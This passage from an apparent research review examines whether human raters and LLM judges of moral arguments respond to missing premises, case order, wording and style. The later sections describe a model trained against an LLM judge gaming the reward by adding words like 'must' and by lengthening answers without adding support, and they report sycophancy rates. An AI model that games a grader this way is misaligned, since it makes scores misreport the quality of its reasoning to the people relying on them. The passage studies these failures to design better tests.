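Participants still rated the inconsistent arguments below the good ones, so the evidence did affect their ratings. Surprisingly, they rated the inconsistent arguments above those that relied on a well-known figure's authority. FORRT lists one successful replication, but Deans-Browne also led that study, so an independent replication would be useful.

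In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) use the term myside bias for this tendency to favor one's own opinions when judging or producing evidence. The Argument Evaluation Test, which Stanovich and West published in 1997, measures how strongly this bias affects a person's judgment of informal arguments. According to a forum post, *How to test rationality?*, the test has 23 items. In each, someone called Dale gives a reason for a belief, a critic objects, and the test-taker evaluates Dale's response to the critic. The correct answer is the median of eight experts' answers.

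One way to separate quality from agreement in such data is to fit an equation for each person:

rating = *a* + *b* × experts' rating + *c* × agreement with Dale's belief.

Someone who judges only the quality of the arguments should have a high *b* and a *c* close to zero. However, according to the post, experts' opinions may not be a sound basis for the answers. If most of the eight experts share a political view, their ratings may reflect it, and someone who shares that view could get a high *b* partly because of it.

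### Philosophers and the trolley problem

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of hypothetical cases affected philosophers' moral judgments about as much as it affected those of two comparison groups. Hiring philosophers to rate moral arguments may therefore not make the ratings less sensitive to order.

*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a larger study of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. One was Switch, in which someone diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker in front of the boxcar, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a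 person in front of it.

On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after Push or Drop. Having just condemned pushing a man to his death, people apparently became less willing to approve of diverting the boxcar. The order also changed how many gave both cases the same rating:

| Participants and cases | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Switch second |
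|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specializing in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The shift looks larger for the ethics specialists than for the other philosophers, but there were only 99 specialists, and the difference could be due to chance.

Wording mattered even more. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Program A saves 200 for certain, while Program B has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. When the options described how many people would be saved, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble. When the same options described how many would die, 79% did. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%. (These percentages combine the disease scenario with a similar one about a nuclear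 accident.)

Schwitzgebel and Cushman consider the defense that choosing differently could be rational if "200 people will be saved" means *at least* 200 and "600 people will die" means *at least* 600. But then the wording should have had the same effect in the second scenario people saw, whereas their second answers moved toward their first. Experts should also have known that the numbers were exact.

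Asking people to think harder didn't reduce the effects of order and wording either. Half of the participants were told to consider other ways of describing the case and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and they took roughly twice as long over the boxcar cases. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, says that later research has confirmed the findings about order.

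In the 2012 study, order also affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, the principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than doing so as a side effect. Acceptance was 62% in one order and 46% in the other. This result did not replicate in 2015, when acceptance was 59% with Switch first and 62% with Switch second, a difference well within chance. The choice of cases still affected philosophers' views on another principle, about harming someone face to face. Among those who had seen Drop, 32% said such harm was morally better than harm at a distance, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push.

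### What unstable verdicts imply about experts as graders

These experiments collected verdicts on cases and opinions about principles, not scores for arguments. Philosophers could disagree with their own earlier verdict on Switch and still reliably notice that P2 is missing from the egg argument. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study by Deanna Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence substantially better than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. Muenchow, Richter and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which psychological scientists outperformed first-year psychology students at judging the plausibility of informal arguments and at spotting fallacies.

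The unstable verdicts matter most if experts score arguments on overall quality. A philosopher who has just read about a brutal way of saving lives may find a premise about ends and means more acceptable than before, and so give a higher score to any argument that contains it. Telling experts to treat the premises as true should reduce this effect, though none of these studies tested that.

Moving Switch from first to second place changed its rating by a full point on a seven-point scale, which could easily be larger than the effect of deleting a premise. If every expert scores the original egg argument first and the shortened version second, the tester can't separate the effect of the deletion from that of the order. This is another reason to give each version to different people, in random positions among other arguments.

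### Who seems to have written it

Raters may also respond to signs of who wrote an argument. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, studied this with answers to 60 scenarios, most of them moral dilemmas. Thirty people and two GPT-3.5 models, which are several generations old, gave a yes-or-no answer to each scenario and a short justification. Another 230 people each read roughly 46 of these answers. They guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, then said whether they agreed with the answer and with its justification. The researchers measured agreement by averaging the last two responses.

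Participants guessed the author correctly 64% of the time when the AI answers came from the older model and 71% when they came from the newer one. The wording influenced their guesses more consistently than it influenced their agreement:

| Cue | Guess about the author | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Longer text | More often AI | No detectable effect |
| Typos | More often human | No detectable effect |
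| First-person pronouns | More often human | An effect only after an AI had rewritten the AI answers to seem human |
| Cost-benefit words, such as "lives" and "save" | More often AI, at least in the rewritten answers | Lower |

The paper's abstract states that cues including length and typos influenced both detection and agreement, but the results section reports no direct effect of length or typos on agreement.

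People agreed less with answers that used cost-benefit words, but these words were common in answers to dilemmas such as whether a doctor should kill one patient to save five. People often rejected the killing itself, so they would probably have disagreed with any justification for it. Their lower agreement therefore doesn't show that they think cost-benefit reasoning gives weak support. A fairer test would keep the dilemma and the verdict fixed and change only the reason.

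People agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, regardless of who wrote them. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias and suggest that people favor their own group. But the participants formed these beliefs themselves, so they may also have decided that a machine wrote an answer because they found it cold or wrong. Settling this would require randomly labeling the same text "human" for some readers and "AI" for others.

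Believing that an AI wrote something doesn't always make it less persuasive. In one study from *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett), participants rated human advisors as more trustworthy but found advice from language models equally persuasive in everyday dilemmas.

Readers' preferences did not match their beliefs about authorship. In the dilemmas that required harming someone directly, they agreed more with the AI answers than with the human ones, although the difference was clear only for the newer model. Garcia and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers to under 120 characters, simplify the language and add occasional typos. Readers agreed about equally with these edited answers and the human answers to the same dilemmas.

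The older model's original answers had no clear advantage for the rewriting to remove, so the results don't establish that polished writing had made the AI answers more acceptable. Cutting a paragraph to a sentence or two may also remove reasons as well as style. To test support, the rewriting would have to keep every premise, and someone would have to check that it did.

### What does a rating of moral expertise measure?

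In the second of their two studies, published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues had 900 people rate advice on 50 dilemmas. The advice came from GPT-4o or from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the "Ethicist" column in *The New York Times*. According to *Scientific American*, raters found GPT-4o's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than Appiah's. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In the first study, people rated explanations by a GPT model slightly above those of ordinary participants.

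The dilemmas had no answer key, so the correctness rating could only measure whether the advice seemed correct to the raters, even though it sounds the most like a measure of reasoning. Someone might give a high rating because the advice matched their own view or was kind to the person asking. Advice can also be good without containing much argument. If GPT-4o and Appiah recommended different things, the ratings may reflect the recommendations more than the reasons.

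An earlier comparison has prompted a similar dispute. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues had people rate ten pairs of answers to moral questions, with one answer in each pair by a university student and the other by GPT-4. The raters judged the GPT-4 answers more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes this preference to style.

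Altering the advice could help resolve both disputes. A tester could remove the principle that connects the facts to the recommendation while keeping the tone, length and recommendation the same. If people still rated the advice just as correct and thoughtful, and other readers confirmed that the missing principle mattered, the ratings could not have depended on it. High ratings would still be useful to a company that wants people to like its model's advice, but they would be a poor standard for a grader of arguments.

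### Can human ratings be the standard for automated graders?

None of the experiments described here involved deleting a premise from a moral argument and asking people to score the rest. Lord and colleagues changed the results of studies, Schwitzgebel and Cushman changed the order and wording of cases, and Deans-Browne and Singmann combined opposing evidence. The annotators did rate learner essays that had been shortened by deletions, but their agreement was low and there was no control deletion. It is therefore still unclear how well people's scores track support in moral arguments, so those scores are a doubtful standard for automated graders.

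People seem better suited to checking edits than to supplying the correct scores. Before their first two experiments, Deans-Browne and Singmann had 49 people compare their good and bad arguments side by side to confirm that the good ones seemed better. Comparing arguments fairly is easier than scoring them fairly because both arguments can have the same conclusion. However, the group was mostly Democrats, and a check on moral arguments should include people from both sides.

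If a tester wants scores from people, the human graders need the same perturbation tests as the automated ones, and the groups who see each version need a similar mix of opinions. Suppose sympathetic readers score the egg argument two points higher than unsympathetic ones, whatever its premises. If 70% of the original's readers are sympathetic but only 50% of readers of the version without P2 are, the average score will drop by 0.4 points even if nobody notices the deletion.

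Even with random assignment, small groups can differ by chance in their mix of opinions. With 30 readers per version and opinion evenly divided, these differences can shift the comparison by about half a point either way. The tester can avoid this by asking people's views on caged eggs beforehand and putting equal numbers from each side in every group. The tester could then compare an automated grader with the change in each side's scores when P2 is removed, instead of with the scores themselves.

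## How do language models respond when moral arguments are altered?

A language model can do two jobs with moral material. It can judge a case, for example by deciding whether it is wrong to buy eggs from caged hens, which produces a verdict. Or it can grade an argument about the case, which produces a score. Most published experiments that alter moral texts have collected verdicts. Their results don't always apply to scores, because the same edit can call for different responses:

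| Edit to the egg argument | Verdict on buying the eggs | Score for support |
|---|---|---|
| Delete P2, the principle about suffering | Stays the same | Falls |
| Reverse the conclusion | Stays the same | Falls sharply |
| Cite a convincing study for P1 | May become firmer | Stays the same, if the grader already assumes P1 |
| Add a sentence about a picnic | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Deleting P2 removes support from the argument but changes nothing about hens or eggs, so a model that already accepts the principle should keep its verdict. A stable verdict is therefore no evidence that the model would miss the gap when grading the argument. Only the sentence about the picnic calls for the same response in giving a verdict and in grading, so verdict studies are most useful for learning how models handle control edits.

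### Rewriting everyday dilemmas

For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from *Am I the Asshole?*, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was at fault. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eleven altered versions of each post. Two reviewers checked 100 of these versions and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. Four other models then decided who was at fault.

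The edits fell into three groups. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Changes of viewpoint retold the post in a neutral first-person or third-person voice. Persuasive additions included remarks such as the narrator's friends taking their side. The table shows how often each group changed the verdict, and how often three runs on the unaltered post failed to agree:

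| Model | Surface edit | New viewpoint | Persuasive addition | Identical runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of surface edits as mostly noise because the 7.5% flip rate lies within the range of self-disagreement, roughly 4% to 13%. This comparison slightly understates the effect. The last column counts posts on which any of three runs differed, whereas a flip means that one new run differed from the majority of those three. Suppose a model can give two verdicts on a post and gives the less common one with probability *p*. If *p* is 5%, the chance that the three runs disagree is 3*p*(1 − *p*), or 14%, but the chance that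 a new run differs from their majority is only about 6%. The noise floor is therefore well below the figures in the last column, and the surface edits probably had a small real effect.

Removing a sentence was a control deletion here, rather than a test of deleting a premise, because the edit had to leave the conflict intact. Few flips are therefore the right result, but they don't show what happens when an edit removes a sentence that matters.

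Changing the narrator's point of view had a much larger effect, though the retelling also dropped the forum's vocabulary, which may have contributed. A tester who grades arguments containing a personal story should include a change in point of view among the control edits.

Some persuasive additions backfired. In one post, a man had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. Across all posts, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. This could be reasonable for a verdict, since a person's attitude can be part of what they did wrong. It is harder to justify when grading an argument, because a writer's confidence doesn't change how well the argument is supported.

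Changing the instructions affected verdicts about as much as changing the viewpoint. On 100 unaltered posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the prompt asked for an explanation first, and 22.5% changed when the same instructions were moved into the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. Likewise, if a tester scores the original argument under one prompt and the shortened version under another, the prompt alone could produce the difference in scores.

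### Irrelevant stories and irrelevant facts

Emotional text can also affect verdicts when it is irrelevant to the case. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 short stories and pictures, such as a story about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. They placed these before moral questions and measured how the probability of each answer changed. In dilemmas with no clear answer, the stories shifted these probabilities by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

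The effect could be large even in clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. After unpleasant stories, Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, was 30 points less likely to choose the moral action. Most of that drop can't be due to the unpleasantness, because in these cases unpleasant stories never lowered the probability by more than about 9 points compared with neutral ones. Putting almost any story before the question seems to have affected the model's choice.

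GPT-4.1 showed consistently smaller effects than the small models. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made some of them more sensitive.

These findings should apply fairly well to graders, since an irrelevant story should change neither a verdict nor a score. They matter most when an LLM judge scores many arguments in one conversation. An unpleasant argument, such as one about torture, could then affect the score of the next argument, much as a brutal version of the trolley problem affected philosophers' verdicts on the case that followed. Starting a new conversation for each argument avoids this problem.

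Picking out the relevant facts of a case is closer to grading, because a grader also has to find the statements that matter. In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), six models and some members of the public answered questions about moral cases, and raters compared the answers in pairs. One panel of 590 raters judged answers about 12 cases from earlier research and thought four of the six models identified the relevant features better than the public did. Another panel of 586 judged answers about 12 new cases full of irrelevant detail and rated three of the six models below the public and none above it.

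The differences were modest. Raters would prefer GPT-4o's answer to the public's about 58% of the time on the old cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 41% of the time on the new ones. The researchers picked the best human answer for each case, so these figures don't compare the models with a typical member of the public. Besides having different irrelevant details, the new cases were unpublished and contained less morally loaded language, either of which could have made them harder for the models.

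In a later study by some of the same researchers, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases with and without added noise. The noise consisted of irrelevant details, unrelated chat histories or the stories from the experiment by Shaw and colleagues. It often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed similar. On a scale where 1 means the same content, lists for the same case with and without noise averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69.

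Newer models seem better at ignoring irrelevant detail than the 2025 results suggested. But the comparison with unrelated cases is an easy test to pass. Comparing two runs on the same unaltered case would show how much of the remaining difference is noise. Kilov and colleagues also note that a model could score perfectly by giving the same generic list every time, like a grader that gives every argument 7 out of 10.

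### Small edits that should matter

The experiments on irrelevant material can catch models that react too much. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, looked for models that react too little. They took 30 short descriptions of behavior and changed a few words, or even a single letter, so that the meaning changed a lot. Separate groups of people rated the two versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and several models rated both:

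| Edit | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him becomes to "shave" him | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release "wrongfully" convicted prisoners becomes "rightfully" | 2.60 to −1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill "stray cats" becomes "rats" | −2.78 to 1.24 | −3.96 to −1.59 |

Across all 30 items, the edits moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, Llama-3.1 70B's by 1.18 and GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42. On the original wording, every model's ratings had a correlation of at least 0.97 with people's. Agreement with human ratings on familiar items therefore did not show whether the models would respond to a change in meaning.

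Some of the edited sentences were bizarre, such as one about closing an elevator door before an elderly mosquito could get in. The instructions said that odd words were not errors, but the models may still have treated them as typing mistakes and rated the more familiar sentence instead. A grader that silently corrected arguments in this way would undo the tester's edit, as would one that filled in a deleted premise.

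The models in this experiment rated acts, but a model grading arguments could easily have the same problem. Suppose an argument condemns a man for cutting off an elder's beard to shame him. Changing "shame" to "shave" removes most of the argument's support, but a grader that missed the change would give it the same score. These models are now old, and the strongest current ones would probably catch most of these edits. Swapping a word in one premise of a longer argument would be a harder test for them.

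### Can a checklist register a missing premise?

Studies that score moral reasoning rather than collect verdicts often use a checklist. The best-known example is *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,000 moral dilemmas with 23,018 criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something a response should never do, to +3, for something it must do. An LLM judge reads a model's reasoning and answers yes or no for each criterion. The score is roughly the share of the total weight that the response handles correctly.

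Chiu and colleagues checked whether the rubrics favored one side. Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average. Equally good opposing arguments should get similar scores, but a grader that ignored the conclusions would also pass this check, because it didn't include a version with the conclusions swapped.

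How a checklist responds to a deleted premise depends on what its criteria require. A small rubric for the egg argument might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Full argument | Without P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hens' suffering | 3 | Met | Met |
| Mentions the price of eggs | 2 | Met | Met |
| Mentions the risk to human health | 2 | Met | Met |
| Gives a principle that makes the suffering a reason not to buy the eggs | 3 | Met | Not met |

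Deleting P2 lowers the score from 100% to 70%. Without the last criterion, the score would be 100% with or without P2, because the other three criteria only require the argument to mention something. A checklist can therefore detect a missing premise only if one of its criteria requires the link that the premise provides, and if the LLM judge looks for that link in the text instead of supplying it.

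About 39% of *MoReBench*'s criteria concern identifying relevant considerations, and another 24% concern how the response combines them. A typical dilemma has 23 criteria with an average absolute weight of about 2.25, or roughly 52 in total, so failing one criterion with a weight of 3 would lower the score by only about 6% of the full range. That drop could disappear if the judge also scored an unrelated criterion differently.

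A correction for length could turn the drop into a rise. Longer responses have more chances to meet criteria, so a stricter version of the benchmark multiplies the average score by 1,000 and divides it by the average number of characters. The egg argument has 235 characters, or 180 without P2. If deleting P2 didn't change which criteria were met, the formula would raise the score by about 30%. The correction is for comparing models over many dilemmas, and it would be a mistake to use it in a deletion test.

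In *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that the correction rewards short responses that satisfy the criteria without revealing much reasoning. They also object more generally that a checklist may reward a response for mentioning considerations that play no part in its conclusion.

### Changing the checklist instead of the argument

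In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) defend the models, which had scored fairly low on this benchmark. Under the human experts' instructions, each criterion should reflect what most good responses would include and should not depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this rule and proposed rewrites, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. This process changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%. When Zhu and Lazar rescored the same responses, the average across 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

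This experiment changed the rubric but not the arguments. It shows that a score can depend heavily on the wording of the criteria, but since the arguments stayed the same, it can't show whether the score depends on the support in them.

The gain also doesn't show that the new scores are more accurate. A broader criterion is easier for any response to meet, including a bad one. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, rose from 69.7 to 89.0, which put it level with much larger models. Perhaps small models reason this well, or perhaps the new criteria no longer separate good responses from mediocre ones. Chiu and colleagues had experts write deliberately poor, middling and good reasoning for 30 dilemmas. Scoring those texts with the rewritten criteria would help show which explanation is right.

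The broader criteria could be worse at detecting missing premises. Zhu and Lazar criticize human criteria that combine several demands, such as identifying a consideration and explaining how it affects the reasoning. They have a point that each criterion should test one thing, but the demand for an explanation is the part that an argument with a missing premise would fail. If a rewritten criterion keeps "considers the hens' suffering" but drops "explains why it matters more than the price", the egg argument will pass with or without P2. It would be better to split the original criterion in two.

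Another of their results suggests that a text may need little argument to score well on a checklist. They asked models to write a rubric for a dilemma instead of responding to it, then had the judge look for the human experts' points in that rubric. GPT-5.4's rubrics covered 88.0% of the human content, while its ordinary responses scored 68.2%. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 81.2% and 54.4%. A rubric lists things to consider, with no premises supporting a conclusion, yet the rubrics scored higher than responses that attempted to reason. The comparison isn't exact, because the judge was asked a more lenient question about the rubrics.

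Zhu and Lazar argue from this result that models have more ethical knowledge than their responses show, which seems right. They also accept that this method cannot test for fallacies or for coherence with the main argument.

### Explanations that sound advanced

A grader could also reward the language of moral philosophy. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. LLM judges assigned each response to one of Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The judges put 86% of the responses in the top two stages, compared with about 20% of people by the researchers' rough figures. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, ranging from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem.

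Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to sound like mature moral thinkers. They also report that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for actions that fit a lower stage. This second finding is harder to interpret because Kohlberg's stages describe people's reasons, not their choices. Someone could steal a drug for a dying spouse out of self-interest or out of respect for life, so whether the reason and the action match depends on how the researchers assigned a stage to the action.

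The reasons may still support the conclusions, since appeals to human dignity may be good reasons in all six dilemmas. But the similarity of the responses suggests a test. A tester could take a model's explanation for one dilemma, replace the names and obvious details, and attach it to the decision in another. If an LLM judge gave the moved explanation the same score as the original, and human checkers agreed that it fitted the new case worse, the judge would be scoring how the explanation sounds.

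### What would a full test use?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that deletes premises from moral arguments and records how LLM judges' scores change. Some studies ask about support in unaltered arguments, but asking a judge about support doesn't ensure that its answer depends on support. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025), people rate from 1 to 4 whether a specific moral rule follows from an abstract value, though the top mark also requires the reasoning to be convincing. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) compares moral arguments in a self-judged tournament, where the LLM judge has to consider whether the premises "give enough support".

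A full test needs moral arguments with clearly separated premises and conclusions. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, built a small set that could serve as a starting point. They had a language model extract arguments from three encyclopedia articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and rewrite each one as explicit premises and a conclusion. Experts reviewed the arguments and kept about two-thirds. They rejected some of the others because the premises didn't justify the conclusion, and those could serve as weak arguments for the test.

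The set has a different purpose at present. Models see the premises and try to recover the conclusion, or see the conclusion and try to recover the premises. One of the examples is the philosopher Robert Nozick's argument about an experience machine, which would give its user a life of maximum pleasure cut off from reality. It has three premises, here in shortened form:

- N1: If pleasure and pain were all that mattered, it would be irrational to refuse the machine.
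- N2: It is not irrational to refuse the machine.
- N3: Refusing is rational because friendship, knowledge and achievement have value of their own, apart from pleasure.
- Conclusion: Pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value.

Although this is a well-formed argument, it is a poor one for single deletions. N3 practically contains the conclusion, so deleting N1 or N2 makes little difference to a grader that assumes the stated premises are true. Deleting N3 makes little difference either, because N1 and N2 are nearly sufficient together. A good grader could therefore ignore every single deletion. The tester should remove N3 first and use the shorter argument as the original. The table of expected movements then gives these predictions:

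| Edit to N1 and N2 | Expected support |
|---|---|
| Delete N1 | Falls, since nothing stated connects refusing the machine with what has value |
| Delete N2 | Falls, since N1 only says what would follow if pleasure and pain were all that mattered |
| Weaken N2 to "Some people would refuse the machine" | Falls, since those people might be irrational |
| Swap the machine in N1 for a painkiller | Falls, since N2 is still about the machine |
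| Add "The machine would use a lot of electricity" | Stays the same |
| Reverse the conclusion | The premises now count against it |
| Put N3 back | Rises slightly or stays the same |

People would still have to confirm these predictions, and the deletions need a control of the same length. The test may also fail on arguments that were in a model's training data. When Kierans and colleagues removed the source text and left only the premises, models recovered the conclusions about as well as before, and sometimes better, probably because they had been trained on the arguments. An LLM judge that recognizes Nozick's experience machine may likewise fill in N2 from memory and miss the gap.

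The tester can keep an argument's structure and change its subject. For example, the new argument could be that if pay were all that mattered in a job, turning down the best-paid job would be irrational, but it isn't, so pay is not all that matters. Premise recovery can then help the tester choose which premises to delete, since a judge may well fill in any premise that other models usually recover.

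Reconstructed arguments can also provide edits that should raise a score. An example in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) concludes that there are no objective moral absolutes. Its premises are that if there are none, cultures will disagree widely about moral issues, and that cultures do disagree widely. This is a fallacy, because cultures could disagree even if there were absolutes. Reversing the conditional, so that wide disagreement implies that there are no absolutes, makes the argument valid and barely changes its wording. Many readers will find the new premise harder to believe, so a grader that scores plausibility might lower the argument's score, while one that scores how well the premises, if true, support the conclusion should raise it.

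The existing set is too small and too dependent on one model for a finished test. A single annotator built it, and the LLM judge that marks the recovered claims has only moderate agreement with human markers (Cohen's κ of about 0.52). The judge's unreliability matters less here, because a deletion test would use the arguments and not the judge's marks.

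## Do the tests still work once models are trained against them?

Suppose a grader lowers the egg argument's score from 8 to 5 when a tester deletes P2, and leaves it at 8 when the tester deletes a filler sentence. Suppose it also adds half a point for every extra "must", which the tester never notices because ordinary arguments contain few of them. A model that learns to raise its scores could leave out P2 and regain the 3 points by writing "must" six more times. With ten extra uses of "must", the argument gets the maximum score of 10 with or without P2, so the deletion test no longer shows the drop it showed on ordinary arguments.

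This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it. Picking the best-scoring of several texts, as Xu and colleagues did with mathematical solutions, puts mild pressure on the measure. Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on it because it repeatedly adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more likely. Developers can also make the test part of the reward, for example by giving the model a higher score whenever deleting a step changes its answer. The model may then learn to pass in ways that have nothing to do with good reasoning.

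### A model that judged its own moral arguments

The closest experiment on moral arguments is the self-judged tournament in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. Marius De Kuthy Meurers, Aaron Parisi and Bernd Bohnet of Google DeepMind wanted to know whether rewarding a model for good arguments would also improve its moral judgment. They had a language model extract 185 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and write the competing duties as logical formulas. Using a logic program, they confirmed that in 156 of the dilemmas a person could fulfil either duty but not both.

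A small Gemma 4 model then argued each of the 156 dilemmas from five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. It wrote eight answers per prompt and compared every pair in both orders. The instructions listed Wachsmuth and colleagues' 15 dimensions of quality, but only the overall preference counted towards the reward. If the preference reversed when the answers swapped places, the pair counted as a tie. To allow for ties, the researchers used an extension of the Bradley-Terry model:

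P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + νγⱼ), where ν is greater than 1.

If ν is 2, for example, two equally strong answers each win a third of the time and tie the remaining third. A penalty then lowered the reward for answers that were long compared with the others in their group of eight.

On ordinary arguments, the judge agreed with people fairly well. The researchers gave it 15,000 pairs of crowd-rated arguments on 15 debate topics. It chose the same argument in both orders for about two-thirds of the pairs, and 78.5% of those choices matched the human ratings. Agreement was 55.0% when people rated the two arguments similarly and 93.3% when their ratings differed most. A much larger Gemma model reached 80.4% overall and changed its choice far less often when the order was swapped.

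Training changed the wording of the answers. Between the model's first and second pass through the dilemmas, "must" and "should" became 24% to 49% more frequent, depending on the ethical viewpoint. "Because" became 22% to 29% less frequent under four viewpoints and hardly changed under the fifth. The reward favored words like "must" more than any other feature of style the researchers measured.

This isn't necessarily bad. An answer with more "musts" may state its principles more openly, as P2 does, and one with fewer "becauses" may introduce its reasons in another way. "Thus" became more common, for instance. But the model's judgment on other tests mostly failed to improve:

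| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sycophancy: sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the framing of a request for advice | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model gave steadier verdicts, but it was about as sycophantic as before and slightly worse on the last two measures, framing acceptance and fable accuracy. The level of framing acceptance is uncertain because each model scored its own replies. When the larger Gemma model scored the original model's replies, it found framing acceptance in 54.3% of them, compared with 5.2% when the original model scored itself. The larger model also found an increase after training. Choosing the moral of a fable may also test reading as much as moral judgment. In a variant where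 training also adjusted the model's private reasoning, fable accuracy fell by only about one point, so the original design may explain part of the decline.

Steady verdicts were also easy to get without training. When the researchers put four selected examples in the original model's prompt, reversals fell to 2.1%. Sycophancy also fell, to 26.8%, but framing acceptance rose to 29.0%. A model can pass an order test by following any fixed rule, including a bad one, so passing is weak evidence that its verdicts are good.

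### Did the judge reward rhetoric?

The researchers worried that the judge was rewarding persuasive style. In the crowd-rated pairs with a clear overall winner, its overall preference had matched its preference on rhetoric 93.7% of the time and its preference on logic 82.4% of the time. On the trained model's own answers, however, the overall reward correlated most with the judge's ratings for dialectic (0.94), then logic (0.68), and least with rhetoric (0.53). The judge's behavior on ordinary arguments therefore did not reliably predict what it would reward in the trained model's answers.

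These correlations don't rule out that the judge favored style. It gave all four ratings in a single response, so a confident tone could have raised its rating for dialectic as well as rhetoric. The effect of a preference can also persist after a correction, as it did with length. Before the length penalty, the judge favored longer answers. The penalty removed that advantage within each group of eight, but the average answer still grew from 780 to 1,078 words because comparing answers within a group can't penalize growth they all share.

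*Consistency Is Not Validity* reports an order test but no deletion test on the model's arguments. A deletion test could have shown whether the judge still responded to support as the style changed. A tester could measure the judge's selectivity on the model's first and second answers to the same dilemma, using the main principle as the deleted premise. If selectivity was positive for the first answers but about zero for the second, training would have led the model to arguments on which the judge no longer tracked support.

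The tester could also add "We must recognize that" before an existing premise, which adds a "must" but no support. A higher score would be direct evidence that the judge rewards the style. The test should use both the original judge and the trained one, because the judge shares weights with the model that writes the arguments and so changed during training. On the crowd-rated pairs, the share of preferences that reversed when the order was swapped rose from 29.9% to 38.5% during training, although the same model's moral verdicts became steadier.

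### When the edit becomes the reward

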